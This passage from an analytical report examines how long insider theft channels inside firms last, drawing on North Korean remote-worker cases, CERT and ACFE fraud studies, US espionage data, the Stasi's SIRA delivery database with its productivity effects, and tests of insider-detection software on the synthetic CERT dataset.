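The FBI says the North Korean workers "almost always exfiltrate data", because most of them must record their screens so that their daily work can be checked. If so, even a worker who only wants the wages regularly sends out pictures of the employer's code and documents. Such a worker still has reason to do the job well enough to keep it and to avoid alarming the employer, while someone collecting secrets has to open files the job may not call for.

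Taken literally, that would make most of these placements insider channels, since the workers repeatedly take data and presumably deliver it to a supervisor each time. But counting them alongside Williams would be misleading, because the recordings are a way of managing staff and the FBI does not say how often anyone searches them for secrets. These placements fit better in a separate category, for placed workers whose employers' data leaves the firm as a by-product of supervision.

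In at least one case, somebody overseas used the access to steal data. They used a company laptop to open technical files at a California defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. The known access lasted 74 days, from 19 January to 2 April 2024, and some of the stolen data was subject to US arms export controls. The Justice Department described this when it announced the Wangs' sentences, but the Wangs had pleaded guilty to fraud and money laundering conspiracies, not to stealing the data. The person who opened the files has not stood trial, and it isn't public whether they were told to look for the files or came across them.

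US notices from 2025 and 2026 warn that workers have also taken proprietary data and used it to extort money from their employers. This probably makes most sense when a job is ending, because a worker who expects to lose the salary no longer has a reason to protect it and may get a last payment for data already copied. The incentive is similar to that for departure theft, except that the intended buyer is the employer.

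Employers have trouble spotting these workers early. The FBI warns that no single sign identifies them reliably and that much of their behaviour looks like ordinary remote work. It also says that screening applicants by name can block qualified people and harm the victims of identity theft. Some workers now pass whole jobs to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria, so the person doing the work may not know who is collecting the salary.

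### What dismissal leaves behind

When a firm dismisses someone like Williams and closes his accounts, the buyer gets nothing new from him. The same is true of a North Korean programmer who has used only the access that came with the job. The firm can't get back the files or screen recordings already taken.

Dismissing an insider does not remove the programs or devices they planted, or cancel the passwords they stole from colleagues. AT&T's bribed employees captured colleagues' login details, which would have kept working if the company had closed only the bribed employees' accounts. Employers seem to take this risk seriously after finding a North Korean worker. Knoot's victims spent more than $500,000 checking and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid in wages, and the firms in Prince's case spent more than $1 million.

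The argument that access can outlive the insider is stronger than the evidence for it. In 2013 AT&T's employees ran the malicious software themselves while at work, and the court papers don't record whether any of the later devices kept working after the person who connected them had left. The later use of Safran's domain may have been unrelated to Tian. The AT&T case does show that removing both the people and the software can interrupt a scheme, since Fahd needed about a year and new recruits to get back in. If a firm removes only the software, the insider can install it again.

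For the same reason, a single end date can be misleading in these cases. Suppose an employee connects a device in January and resigns in March, and the firm finds the device in December. The insider worked for the outsider for two months, but if the device was sending out files all along, the collection span is eleven months. A case file that records only the resignation would leave out nine months of collection.

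## What collections of case files and employer surveys show about duration

Collections of case files and employer surveys cover far more insiders than the court cases do. The durations they report range from a few weeks, for people who took designs shortly before leaving a firm, to five years or more, for about a quarter of the people in a study of American spies. The results differ largely because the studies measured different things, and none measured how long insider channels in technology firms last.

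### Thefts close to a departure

The CERT Program, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected hundreds of insider cases. It included a case only if the crime happened in the United States, a US court dealt with it, and there was enough information to understand what happened (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013, *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*). The collection therefore leaves out thieves whose employers quietly dismissed them without going to court. The researchers searched news reports and court databases for cases, and trained coders then answered a standard set of questions about each one.

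In 48 cases of intellectual property theft, more than half of the insiders took at least some of the material within 30 days of leaving. An engineer who copied files every month for four years, and once more in the final week, would count towards that majority. The finding is good evidence that a firm can catch many thieves by checking the logs of people who leave, but it provides little evidence of how long those people had been stealing.

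Moore and colleagues then tried to work out how far back an employer should look. For each of 93 cases of intellectual property theft, they needed the exact dates of the last known theft and the insider's departure. They excluded 45 cases because the events had not happened in the required order or the file didn't record the order, and another 22 because the dates were missing or vague, which left 26 cases.

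Researchers fitted a curve to the 26 gaps between last theft and departure, and used it to simulate a thousand more sets of cases. The average gap on the curve is about seven weeks, and the chance that the last theft fell on a particular day drops by about 2% for each day further back from the departure. The simulation suggested that reviewing a leaver's last 60 days would catch about 70% of last thefts, and reviewing only the last three weeks would catch slightly more than 30%.

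These percentages are rough. A standard statistical test showed that the real gaps did not follow the curve, and Moore and colleagues called their results preliminary. They used the curve anyway because 26 cases were too few to rely on alone.

The choice of cases matters more than the fit of the curve. The study included only insiders who had left before their employer discovered the theft. This excludes anyone caught while still in the job, such as Peter Williams at Trenchant or, if the charges are right, Jizhong Chen at Apple. The rule makes sense for a study of how to check departing employees, but it means the 70% figure cannot be used to estimate what share of all thieves steal near a departure.

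The study also assumed that most of the harm comes after the insider leaves, when a new employer starts using the material. If so, catching the last theft is nearly as good as catching the first. In an insider channel, the recipient already has most of the material by the time the insider leaves, so a review at that point mainly helps the firm find out what it has lost.

### Years of fraud in financial firms

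The same programme found a much longer duration when it studied fraud. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, used Secret Service files on 67 insiders, nearly all of them convicted. Most had worked for banks, insurers and other financial firms. On average, in the 47 cases with usable dates, the employee had worked at the firm for more than five years before the fraud began, and about 32 more months passed before anyone detected it.

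The 32-month figure is approximate. Elsewhere the study gives averages for 61 cases of known duration, including a few committed by outsiders, and their combined average is about 25 months. By either figure, the average duration was at least two years.

Managers' schemes lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 months for those of other employees. Among non-managers, schemes by accountants lasted 41 months and those by customer service staff 10. Accountants were often the people who would have checked for fraud, much as Williams ran Trenchant's inquiry into his own leak.

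Some of these insiders stole customers' personal information instead of money, which is closer to copying designs. Their schemes had a median length of 6 months, compared with 19 for the rest. One case resembled an insider channel in a technology firm, although it took place at a bank. A branch manager's father had been in prison with a man who later ran an identity theft ring. The man offered the manager $1,000 for each account and, over three months, asked for the details of 25 named customers. The manager supplied them by phone and on paper. Investigators traced the leak through the bank's access logs, but only after customers reported that their accounts had been compromised.

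Thefts of personal information probably came to light sooner partly because the buyers used the information to take money from people who checked their bank statements. When a competitor uses a stolen chip design, the owner receives no comparable record of it.

The files also give a rough idea of how often outsiders were involved. Of the 67 insiders, 40 worked alone, 12 worked with somebody outside the firm, and one worked only with fellow employees. The researchers couldn't tell for the other 14. Outsiders took part in nearly a quarter of the cases where the answer is known. The count doesn't show who approached whom, and some of the outsiders only helped to collect the money.

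Cummings and colleagues acknowledged that prosecuted cases may be unusual. A firm is more likely to go to the police when the loss is large and it has a real chance of getting money back. Firms also waited nearly five months on average to report a fraud after discovering it, so counting up to the start of the police investigation would overstate the detection lag.

### How long American spies lasted

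The US Department of Defense set up PERSEREC, its personnel security research centre, in 1986, after learning that John Walker, a Navy radioman, had been spying for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the centre's database, compiled from public sources, to compare 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences, grouped by when they began.

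| Length of espionage | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed nothing before being stopped | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 (26%) |
| Less than 1 year | 14 | 10 | 14 | 38 (18%) |
| 1 to 4.9 years | 23 | 16 | 22 | 61 (29%) |
| 5 years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 (27%) |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |

A quarter of the 209 people in this study never passed anything on. Of those who did, three-quarters continued for at least a year and more than a third for at least five years. Of the studies covered here, this one provides the best evidence that a source can continue for years after a first delivery.

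Failed attempts at espionage were unusually common in the 1980s. Herbig attributes them to young enlisted volunteers who tried to make some money from spying and usually failed. The share of long careers has fallen steadily, from 37% of those who began before 1980 to 18% of those who began after 1989. Herbig sees this as good news for the people who catch spies. Part of the fall may not be real, though, because the database could not include a spy who began in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015.

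Of the 207 people whose route is known, 120 volunteered their services and 87 were recruited. Friends or relatives recruited 30 of the 87, and foreign intelligence services recruited the other 57, about 28% of the 207. Williams probably volunteered.

#### What carries over to engineers

Some of the 209 had no current security clearance, including 44% of those who began after 1989. They relied on accomplices, memory, theft, lies or documents they had kept from an earlier job. The database also includes some people who broke export laws or stole trade secrets for foreign governments.

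A few of them were engineers whose cases resemble the ones at Apple. Jeffrey Charlton, who worked for the aircraft and weapons maker Lockheed, was unhappy with the terms of his early retirement in 1989. He took classified documents about Navy programmes with him and later offered them for $100,000 on five occasions in an FBI sting. This was departure theft, so counting the years from the first document to the last offer would make him look like a long-serving source.

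Two of Herbig's findings probably apply to technology firms. People with routine access can take material for years while colleagues regard them as ordinary employees, and more of them start on their own than are recruited. The percentages are harder to apply, because some differences between Herbig's cases and those in technology firms would raise them and others would lower them.

Governments look for spies. The FBI watches the embassies that would-be sellers tend to approach, and its undercover agents pose as buyers. An engineer who wants to sell secrets to a competitor can avoid this by messaging someone they met at a conference. That should make a commercial channel easier to start than one to a foreign government.

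Commercial channels may also end sooner, because the engineer can go to work for the recipient, as the Motorola engineers did. An engineer who moves can bring the files and then help build the product. Someone who spies on a government is usually most useful while still in the job, so the recipient has a strong reason to keep them there.

### What fraud examiners find, and who tells them

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds people committed against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, the same as in the two previous editions and down from 18 months in 2016.

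A third of the frauds were discovered within six months, 13% lasted more than three years and 5% more than five. As in the CERT files, frauds by senior people lasted longer. The median duration was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives.

The gap between ACFE's 12 months and CERT's 32 is larger than the real difference in how long the cases lasted. ACFE reports a median, the length of the middle case, while CERT reports a mean, which a few very long schemes can raise. If ACFE's longest frauds ran for about seven years each, the mean for all its cases would be roughly 18 months. The rest of the gap may come from the kinds of cases that reach the Secret Service.

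Even the 12-month figure may be too high for discovered frauds. ACFE asked each member to describe the largest case they had recently investigated, and larger frauds tend to last longer. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and more than $1.1 million for those that ran past five years. But the survey excludes frauds that nobody discovered and those where investigators couldn't identify the culprit.

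Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, and most of the others came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Automated monitoring and surveillance exposed only a few per cent. In an earlier study of financial firms, Cummings and colleagues also found that software detected few frauds (6%), while audits detected 41%, though nearly half of their files didn't record how the fraud came to light. Tips also exposed several of the technology cases, including those of Chen and Linwei Ding.

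Frauds found by surveillance or automated checks had lasted a median of 6 or 7 months, compared with 24 months for those the firm learned about from the police. ACFE takes this as a reason to invest in active detection. That is plausible, but software may also be best at catching simple schemes that would not have lasted long anyway.

#### Fraud leaves traces that copying doesn't

When an employee steals money, someone may notice it is missing because an account fails to balance, a supplier complains about an unpaid bill, or a customer sees a withdrawal. Fraudsters usually have to falsify records to hide the loss, and the false records can also lead to their discovery. Only 11% of ACFE's cases involved no concealment.

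Firms probably take longer to notice copying than fraud of the same scale, because an engineer who copies a design leaves the original in place. The copying may leave a log entry, and a competitor may release a suspiciously similar product years later, but in the meantime nothing is missing. The fraud figures therefore probably underestimate how long copying goes undetected.

Fraud figures can help estimate how long an insider might go unnoticed, but they are a worse guide to the collection span because they don't show how many insiders will want to continue. An embezzler who wants money every month has to steal every month, whereas an engineer can sometimes copy everything useful in a weekend. The engineer then has no reason to take the risk again unless a recipient keeps asking for more or the firm keeps producing new work.

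One ACFE category includes misuse of confidential customer information, and its median duration is also 12 months. But the same category covers employees who steal stock from a warehouse, and missing stock is much easier to notice than a copied file.

### Why "days to contain" is not a detection lag

Companies that sell security products often quote a much shorter time. According to Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 the year before. Ponemon, a research firm, interviewed 8,750 computing and security staff at 354 organisations about 7,490 incidents.

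DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the study and presented the 67 days as a record low in its press release *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* (2026). DTEX has a commercial interest in the message that better programmes bring quicker results, though its sponsorship doesn't make the figure wrong.

The larger problem is that the 67 days measure a firm's response to an incident. An earlier edition, Ponemon Institute's *2021 Cost of Insider Threats Global Report* (2022), lists containment with investigation and escalation among the activities that follow an incident. By that measure, containment in the Ding case took about eight days, from Google's discovery of the main uploads to the FBI's search of his home, although the detection lag was 587 days. An undiscovered channel has no containment time, so it can't affect the average.

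The average also combines different kinds of incidents. Careless employees caused 53% of them, and outsiders with stolen passwords caused another 20%. Only 27% involved insiders who meant harm, and not all of these were thefts, because Ponemon Institute includes any harmful, unethical or illegal use of data access in this category.

One widely quoted figure does include the time before discovery. *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports IBM's finding that organisations took 247 days on average to identify and contain a data breach. But this average can't be used to show how long insiders go undetected either, because it covers breaches of every kind, including attacks by outside hackers, and includes response time as well as detection time.

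Verizon, a US phone company that also sells security services, publishes a yearly study of data breaches, which is useful for estimating frequency but not duration. In the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), privilege misuse, which means abusing legitimate access, accounts for 3% of breaches, down from 7% in 2025 and 8% in 2024. *Top takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a summary by the security vendor SpyCloud, puts the number of breaches at more than 22,000, so 3% is around 660 cases in a year.

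People inside the organisation played a part in 12% of the breaches, according to SpyCloud. Most of the difference between that figure and the 3% for misuse is probably mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. The share of misuse may have fallen without misuse becoming rarer, because system intrusions grew from 53% to 61% of all breaches over the past year, which would have reduced the other shares.

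Ponemon's 27% is a share of insider incidents, including those caused by carelessness, while Verizon's 3% is a share of all breaches, most of which come from outside, so the two figures don't conflict. Neither figure measures the chance that a given firm has a thief on its staff.

### How weeks and years can both be right

| Source | Who is counted | What the duration measures | Result | Main bias | Who paid |
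|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | 48 US thieves of intellectual property; 26 for the 60-day estimate | Time between a theft and the departure | Over half took something in the last 30 days; about 70% of last thefts in the last 60 | The 26 had all left before discovery | US Department of Defense |
| Cummings and colleagues | 47 insiders, mostly at US financial firms | Start of the fraud to detection | Mean of about 32 months | Almost all convicted | US Department of Homeland Security |
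| Herbig | 209 Americans who spied or tried to | Length of the espionage | 26% passed nothing; 27% lasted 5 years or more | Publicly known offenders only | US Department of Defense |
| ACFE | 2,402 frauds in 143 countries | Start of the fraud to detection | Median of 12 months | Each examiner's largest recent case | ACFE, a professional body |
| Ponemon Institute | 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations | Time to contain the incident | Mean of 67 days | Mostly carelessness; only organisations that had an incident | DTEX, a software vendor |
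| Verizon | More than 22,000 data breaches | No duration | Misuse of access in 3% | Only breaches that somebody noticed | Verizon |

These sources could give different durations for the same case. Suppose an engineer copies designs every month for three years, makes the last copy two weeks before leaving, and is found out a month after leaving. The CERT files on intellectual property would record a theft 14 days before departure. ACFE's method for measuring fraud would give a duration of more than three years. If the firm gets its files back ten days after discovering the theft, a survey of containment times would record ten days.

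Insiders also differ in how long they steal. If 100 thieves started every year, and 80 of them copied files for one week before leaving while the other 20 collected for three years, the median theft would last one week and the mean would be about seven months.

On any given day, however, only one or two of the leavers would be copying, because each is active for a week. About 60 of the long-term collectors would be active, because three years' worth of them overlap. A security team in this example would be right to expect the next thief to start to be a leaver, even though most of the people taking material today would be long-term collectors.

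The 80-to-20 split is invented, and these collections can't show the real one. CERT's estimate left out insiders who were still in their jobs when their employers caught them, Herbig studied mainly espionage against the government, and ACFE's members investigate fraud.

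## What the East German spy archives reveal about sources inside Western technology firms

A recipient's records include sources the employer never found, but such records hardly ever become public. The main exception is the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service, which took technology from Western firms for decades and collapsed with the East German state.

### A log of deliveries

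The East German spy service was a branch of the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi. At the end of 1988 its technology section had about 260 full-time staff, in three departments that collected material and a fourth that evaluated it. An evaluator recorded each delivery in a database called SIRA, entering the date, the source's codename and registration number, and a few keywords. From 1980 officers also graded some deliveries for quality. The Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection, describes the database as covering essentially everything the service obtained worldwide.

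After the Berlin Wall fell, the service won permission to dissolve itself and destroyed most of its files in the process. SIRA survived only through "a stroke of luck" (Glitz and Meyersson, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, 2017), and researchers gained access to it at the end of 1998. It contains a description of each delivery but not the documents themselves.

The CIA bought the names for $75,000, according to Physics Today's *The Stasi spies in science*. The historian Kristie Macrakis worked from that material and found that about 40% of the East German service's sources in West German companies, research institutes and universities were stealing scientific and technical secrets.

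The database begins in 1968, so a career that started in 1955 looks thirteen years too short. It also can't show how long careers still under way in 1989 would have lasted. Some of the sources were not insiders at firms, including the most productive one, codenamed Froebel, who worked at the East German embassy in Washington.

### Few sources supplied most of the material

Glitz and Meyersson counted 189,725 items of scientific and technical information and 2,968 registered sources. Half of the sources delivered four items or fewer each, which together made up at most about 3% of the total. The twenty most productive sources, fewer than 1% of them, supplied 42,499 items, or 22%. An item could be anything from a short report to a set of plans, so these counts don't measure the length or value of what was delivered.

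The twenty also lasted a long time:

| Years from first to last delivery | Sources | Still delivering in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 to 14 | 5 | 0 |
| 15 to 20 | 10 | 6 |

The median is between 14 and 15 years. Some start dates are doubtful because seven of the twenty sources have a first delivery dated before the year in their registration number. Officers may have registered these people late, or an earlier source may have used the same codename. Counting those seven from their registration year lowers the median to between 12 and 13 years, still far longer than any insider channel in the modern court cases.

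These careers are not typical, however, because people who deliver for longer usually deliver more, so a list of the most productive sources favours the longest-serving ones. Of the American spies in Herbig's study who passed anything on, only a little over a third lasted five years or more. The East German figures are good evidence that a source can last fifteen years, but they can't reliably be used to estimate how many do.

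Sources who served longer seem to have given the Stasi more material, but not better material. Glitz and Meyersson found that the grades changed almost not at all with the time since a source first appeared, even though one might expect promotions and practice to improve what a source could offer.

#### Who they were and why they stopped

Most of the Stasi's Western informants were men in salaried jobs, mostly engineers or science graduates. Many held mid-level positions rather than heading departments. Until 1961 the Stasi could place insiders by sending them west among the many ordinary migrants. After the Wall closed that route, the Stasi relied more on recruiting people in West Germany, especially at universities. A student who agreed to help and then took a job at a computer firm falls between a recruited insider and a placed one.

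Eleven of the top twenty sources had stopped delivering before 1989. Glitz and Meyersson could not establish why any particular source stopped. They suggest that most had retired or lost their jobs, and that the Stasi withdrew others who were at risk of exposure. The database shows when a source last delivered but not whether the source was caught, so it cannot be used to calculate a detection rate.

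### Named sources in electronics and computer firms

Macrakis's research on individual sources adds some of the detail missing from the database. Gerhard Müller, a physicist, moved to West Germany in 1955 and found work at Standard Electric Lorenz, an electronics company. He supplied the service with information about communication systems for 35 years, until about the time East Germany ceased to exist, and his spying was discovered only afterward. In the 1980s officers generally gave his reports on microelectronics their highest grade.

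Gerhard Arnold, an engineer at IBM's West German subsidiary, supplied the East German intelligence service with documents on software and databases. The service's plan for 1978 described them as having great economic and military importance. In 1979 Werner Stiller, an officer in the service's technology section, defected to the West, and the West Germans then arrested Arnold and other sources. Stiller later called Arnold one of the secret fathers of East German data processing.

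Events on the recipient's side exposed both men. That may be partly due to chance in the choice of cases, but it makes sense for sources who had a careful handler and a job that explained their access. A recipient that runs many sources also puts them all at risk, since one defector can betray several people who have never met.

The database also lists 890 items delivered between 1970 and 1989 by a source codenamed Alfred. This was probably Peter Alwardt, an engineer at the electronics company AEG-Telefunken, who had that codename. A computer expert codenamed Seemann delivered about 4,900 items, some of which helped East German engineers copy the VAX-11/780, a computer made by the American firm DEC. Seemann worked with his wife, so one codename could stand for two people, and the number of registered sources is only an approximate count of individuals.

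### Orders from the factories

The Stasi kept branch offices inside some state-owned industrial groups, where senior employees suggested Western technologies for it to pursue, according to *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024). Carl Zeiss Jena, which made optical equipment, had such an office. Between 1977 and 1989, the firm received material that historians valued at more than 8 million West German marks.

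One order shows how tasking worked. According to Macrakis, as quoted by Glitz and Meyersson, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena applied on 27 November 1986 for documents and samples of the 1-megabit memory chip. The application's number identified the firm and its requested delivery year, 1987. On 27 May 1988, a source codenamed Zelter supplied information on manufacturing such chips, followed by a memory chip on 22 June. Another source, codenamed Joker, obtained the technology for the chip that September.

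The first delivery took eighteen months, in a field where a chip could be out of date a few years after its launch. Even a service with hundreds of sources needed one with access to the particular technology, which is a reason to keep people in place before anyone knows what they will be asked for. The order also shows a channel from the recipient's side. Several sources contributed to the request and none of them completed it, so a prosecutor who found only Zelter would have seen a small part of the operation.

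### Measuring what the secrets were worth

A continuing supply of secrets is valuable only if the recipient can use it. The American Economic Association (2020) reproduced a chart from Glitz and Meyersson's article that compares East German production of small computers with the inflow of intelligence reports. The comparison can't show whether East Germany could use the reports, because a government decision to invest in computers could have raised both even if the reports were useless.

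Glitz and Meyersson compared sixteen industries over two decades. Where they could, they assigned each of the 2,000 most common keywords in the database to one or more industries. "Microelectronics", for instance, counted towards computers and electronics. This linked 151,627 items to at least one industry, and about two-thirds of those concerned computers and electronics.

They then estimated productivity in each industry in East and West Germany. Their measure, total factor productivity, is the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Leaving out some controls that they tested separately, their main equation is:

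Change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (S/Y) + η × P − θ × ln(W/E) + industry effect + year effect + error

- W and E are West and East German productivity in the industry, and the change covers the next three years.
- S is the number of stolen items about the industry that arrived in the previous three years, and Y is the industry's output in East Germany in millions of euros.
- P is the difference between the two countries' patent applications relative to output, which stands in for ordinary research.
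- The second ln(W/E) is the gap at the start, because industries that are far behind tend to catch up anyway.

The industry effects account for lasting differences between industries, such as chemicals and furniture, and the year effects account for events that hit every industry at once. With both included, the analysis tests whether an industry's gap narrowed more than usual after it had received more secrets than usual.

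The estimate of ρ was −0.049, so one extra item per million euros of output went with a gap about 5% smaller three years later. A typical variation in the inflow, 1.4 items, corresponds to a gap about 7% smaller. The result barely changed when the economists left out computers and electronics, so it does not depend on the industry the Stasi favoured most.

#### Using departures to look for a cause

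The correlation could still be misleading if the Stasi sent its sources to industries that were about to catch up for other reasons. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used the departures of sources, which changed the inflow in ways East Berlin had not planned. They identified sources who had delivered an average of at least 20 items a year in an industry and then stopped, and calculated how much they would have delivered had they continued.

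If an engineer in a chemical firm retires, the flow of chemical secrets falls for a reason unrelated to East Germany's plans for its chemical industry. If that industry then does worse than expected, the lost secrets are a plausible cause. In the data, inflows fell after productive sources left, which suggests that the service could not quickly replace them, and productivity suffered. By this method the effect was about two and a half times as large as in the main estimate, although the difference was not statistically significant.

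The argument depends on why the sources left, which the economists didn't know. If West German counterintelligence was catching spies mainly in industries about to advance quickly, the gap would have widened there anyway, and the method would exaggerate the value of the lost secrets. They found no evidence of this and kept the smaller estimate. A second method, using only sources already active in 1970, gave an effect between the two.

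They also tested whether the same inflows predicted changes in West Germany's productivity relative to 18 other developed countries, which did not receive the secrets, and overall found no relationship. This makes it less likely that the inflows merely reflected periods of fast progress in West German industry. The evidence for a causal effect is fairly good, though it comes from only sixteen industries in one country.

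#### How large the gain was

The study's main result grew over successive revisions, and each version expressed it differently. The last column converts the results to a common scale.

| Version | Result without espionage, as stated | East German productivity relative to West German |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2017 | Gap 6.3 percentage points larger | About 6% lower |
| Revised working paper | Gap 9.5% larger | About 9% lower |
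| Published article, 2020 | East-to-West ratio 13.3% lower | 13.3% lower |

The 2017 result is worded misleadingly, because "gap" there means the ratio of West German to East German industrial productivity. That ratio was about 2.9 in 1989 and about 3.1 in the simulation without espionage, an increase of 6.3%. As a percentage difference, the gap grows from 189% to about 207%, or by 18 percentage points. The 9.5% comes from the abstract of the revised *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), and the table is based on the assumption that "gap" means the ratio there too. The best figure to quote is the 13.3% in Glitz and Meyersson (2020), because it comes from the final version.

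Even the smaller 2017 estimate implies a gain of about 4.6 billion euros in 1988, or 7.3 billion West German marks. The Stasi's technology chief claimed benefits of just over 1.5 billion East German marks a year at the end of the 1980s, which would be about a fifth of that gain even if the two currencies had been equal in value. Agencies seldom understate their own usefulness, so the gap is a reason for some caution about the economists' estimate. The service's operating budget of 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year was tiny compared with either figure, though it is unclear whether it included salaries.

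Most of the benefit seems to have come from very few items. Officers graded about 40% of the deliveries and rated only 2.8% of those "very valuable". In the regression, these items had by far the largest effect per item. The far more common "average" and "valuable" items had no clear effect, although items graded as poor also appeared to help, which doesn't fit the pattern. Still, the results suggest why a recipient would want to keep a source for years. If only one delivery in 36 is very useful, a source who stops after four will probably never provide one.

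### Keeping up without catching up

Macrakis has long argued that the programme ultimately failed. In *Science and the Stasi* (2009), she contends that a country gains from espionage only if it can absorb the stolen ideas into its own research. A scientific system built on copies will rarely lead the world, particularly in a fast-moving field like computing, and each batch of smuggled documents keeps it dependent on the next. According to the publisher's summary of her book *Seduced by Secrets*, the Stasi also overestimated how many problems secrets could solve.

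The history of East German computing supports her. Engineers copied the IBM 360, the leading mainframe of the 1960s, but espionage "hit a wall" in the late 1970s and 1980s, according to a Science article excerpted by OODA Loop. The obstacle was advanced computing, particularly the memory chip. A factory that had the plans for a chip still needed the equipment, materials and experience to make it in quantity.

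Glitz and Meyersson also found some statistical support for dependence. Industries that received more secrets later applied for fewer patents. At the average inflow, their estimate implies that espionage reduced East German patenting by roughly a third, though the evidence is weaker than for productivity. They used patents because they had no consistent data on research spending, although the result is often described as a fall in spending. Patenting can fall even if spending does not, since engineers who spend a year adapting a stolen design are doing development work that they can hardly patent.

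In the 2017 simulation, the lost patenting cancelled about a quarter of the gain from the secrets, so espionage still left East German industry more productive than it would otherwise have been. Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017) quotes Macrakis as saying that the economists "basically quantified" her qualitative work. However, they call the programme a success, judging it against how East Germany would have done without the secrets, while she calls it a failure, judging it by whether the country achieved the technological strength it wanted.

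In computers and electronics, espionage seems to have helped East Germany even though its productivity gap with West Germany grew. West Germany was about 4.8 times as productive in this industry in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, despite some 100,000 stolen items. In the 2017 simulation, the ratio reaches 6.6 by 1989 without them. In the Science article, Meyersson described espionage as "a way to keep up" and not a way to become a world leader.

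The 6.6 is probably too high, however. The simulation applies the same average effect to every industry, but in a separate test, secrets helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. In the quarter of observations with the widest gaps, the effect was small and could have been zero. Computers and electronics, the industry the Stasi cared about most, had one of the widest gaps, so Macrakis's argument is strongest there and the economists' is strongest in other industries.

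Neither account can show what East Germany would have achieved if the same engineers had worked on its own designs from the start. Some historians also question the service's reputation for success. *Out of Sight* (2008) does so through the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, one of the service's most capable agents.

### How far this applies to technology firms today

The Western trade embargo made stealing technology unusually attractive to East German firms, because they could not legally buy much of it. A company that can buy the same chips as its rivals has less to gain from theft. The economists found that secrets were about equally useful in industries with more and less access to imports, but every East German industry faced restrictions, so this is weak evidence about a firm that faces none.

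The planned economy helped keep sources in place longer. An East German factory had little use for a Siemens engineer who had left Siemens, whereas Hytera hired its sources away from Motorola. The service also had trained officers, couriers and false documents, and could wait decades for results, which few companies would do. The careers in the database are therefore probably close to the longest a commercial channel could last. They are a better guide to how long a modern intelligence service might keep a source inside a technology firm.

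Working with paper documents probably also lengthened sources' spying careers. A source who carried copies out in a briefcase needed years to take as much as Xiaolang Zhang moved to a laptop in a weekend, and the copying left little evidence for an employer to examine later.

Theft may do more damage today because the recipient often sells to the same customers as the firm it steals from. East and West German firms sold mostly in separate markets, and Glitz and Meyersson found no measurable harm to West German productivity. A modern recipient may also have a much smaller technological gap to close than East Germany had in computing, and the economists' results suggest that such a recipient would gain more from each document.

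## How monitoring performs, and how long undiscovered channels may last

The East German archives show that some sources inside Western firms lasted more than ten years, but we can't tell from them how likely an employer was to catch one. Today that depends partly on monitoring software, which compares what employees do on the firm's systems with their own past behaviour or that of their colleagues. In published tests, this software finds many insiders but also flags so many honest employees that a firm could take months to reach the guilty ones. The channels that firms discover tend to be shorter than the ones they miss, so long channels may exist even if most court cases involve short ones.

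### Tests on invented employees

Firms seldom let outsiders study their logs, which contain private information about staff. Most researchers therefore use the CERT dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, a set of invented logs covering about 500 days at an imaginary organisation. The logs record logins, emails, web visits, and the use of files and removable drives. A few of the simulated employees steal files or sabotage systems.

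Version 4.2 of the test is easier than version 6.2 because it has 70 insiders among 1,000 employees, rather than 5 among 4,000. Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies in *The Cert Dataset Decade* and found that nearly half used version 4.2 and fewer than a quarter used version 6.2. They argue that this has inflated the field's results.

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) describes a test on the hard version. A simulated committee of 25 reviewers updated its suspicion of each employee every day and intervened once the suspicion passed a threshold. Three reviewers were deliberately unreliable, to test whether bad advice would mislead the rest. At the best setting, the committee stopped 28.3% of the insiders (about 1.4 of the five) before they sent any data out, and it wrongly flagged 1.54% of the honest employees (about 62 people). With nine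 unreliable reviewers, it stopped only 17.5% of the insiders in time. A stricter threshold removed most of the early warnings, because the evidence built up too slowly.

The same researchers tried a rival detector based on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It missed every insider when three reviewers were unreliable and 95% of them when nine were. Yet *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) says the detector's developers had reported an accuracy of 96.61% on several CERT versions combined. Accuracy means very little when insiders are this rare, because a program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9% of the employees in version 6.2. The comparison may also be unfair to the transformer, since the researchers were promoting their own method and used their own simulation of how employees react to being watched.

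Other methods have done better on version 6.2. Flynt cites a language model that reached an F1 score of 0.89 after Song and colleagues trained it further on descriptions of employee behaviour. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of insider activity the detector finds, and a perfect score is 1.

An easier test shows how much the number of insiders affects the results. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (Kausar, Muallem and colleagues, 2026) used 252 employees from version 4.2, including all 70 insiders. Simple rules caught all 70 but produced about 80 false alarms a day. The paper's own method, which raises an alarm only when several kinds of evidence agree, caught 57, with about 6 false alarms a day. Of the employees it flagged, 57.6% were insiders.

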